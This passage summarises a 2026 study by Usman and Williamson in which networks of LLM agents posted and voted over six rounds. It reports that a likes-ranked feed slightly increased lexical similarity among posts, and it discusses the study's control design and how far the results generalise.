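Most of these problems arise because the agents are standing in for people. Some networks already have AI agents as their actual users. Researchers studying those networks want to know how the agents themselves behave, so it doesn't matter whether the agents resemble people.

The testbed in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, August 2026) takes this approach. Each network had 12 agents, which discussed questions such as whether platforms should label AI content. In each of six rounds, the agents wrote short posts and voted on one another's. In one version, every agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. In the control version, agents saw only the topic.

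The ranked feed made the agents' final posts more alike in wording. On a scale from 0 (no shared vocabulary) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions), similarity rose by 0.008 across four small models and by 0.011 across three larger ones. These increases are tiny but statistically clear, and they don't mean that the agents came to agree. The feed also made some agents more likely to abandon their original side with the small models, but it had no clear effect on side-switching with the larger ones.

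The control agents saw no posts by others, so the similarity may come from reading any posts, whatever their order. Usman and Williamson acknowledge this and propose adding a group with an unranked feed. They also do not apply their results to people or existing platforms, stating that claims about human platforms require evidence from people.

If researchers study agents as users in their own right, the agents don't need to match people, but researchers still need to test several models. Posts by one of the seven, Gemma 4 E4B, became slightly less alike rather than more. A network's owner could also switch its agents to a new model overnight, which might change their behaviour more than a new ranking would. On networks where people and agents talk to each other, researchers would still need human participants to learn how people respond. Some sandbox tools already allow such mixed groups.
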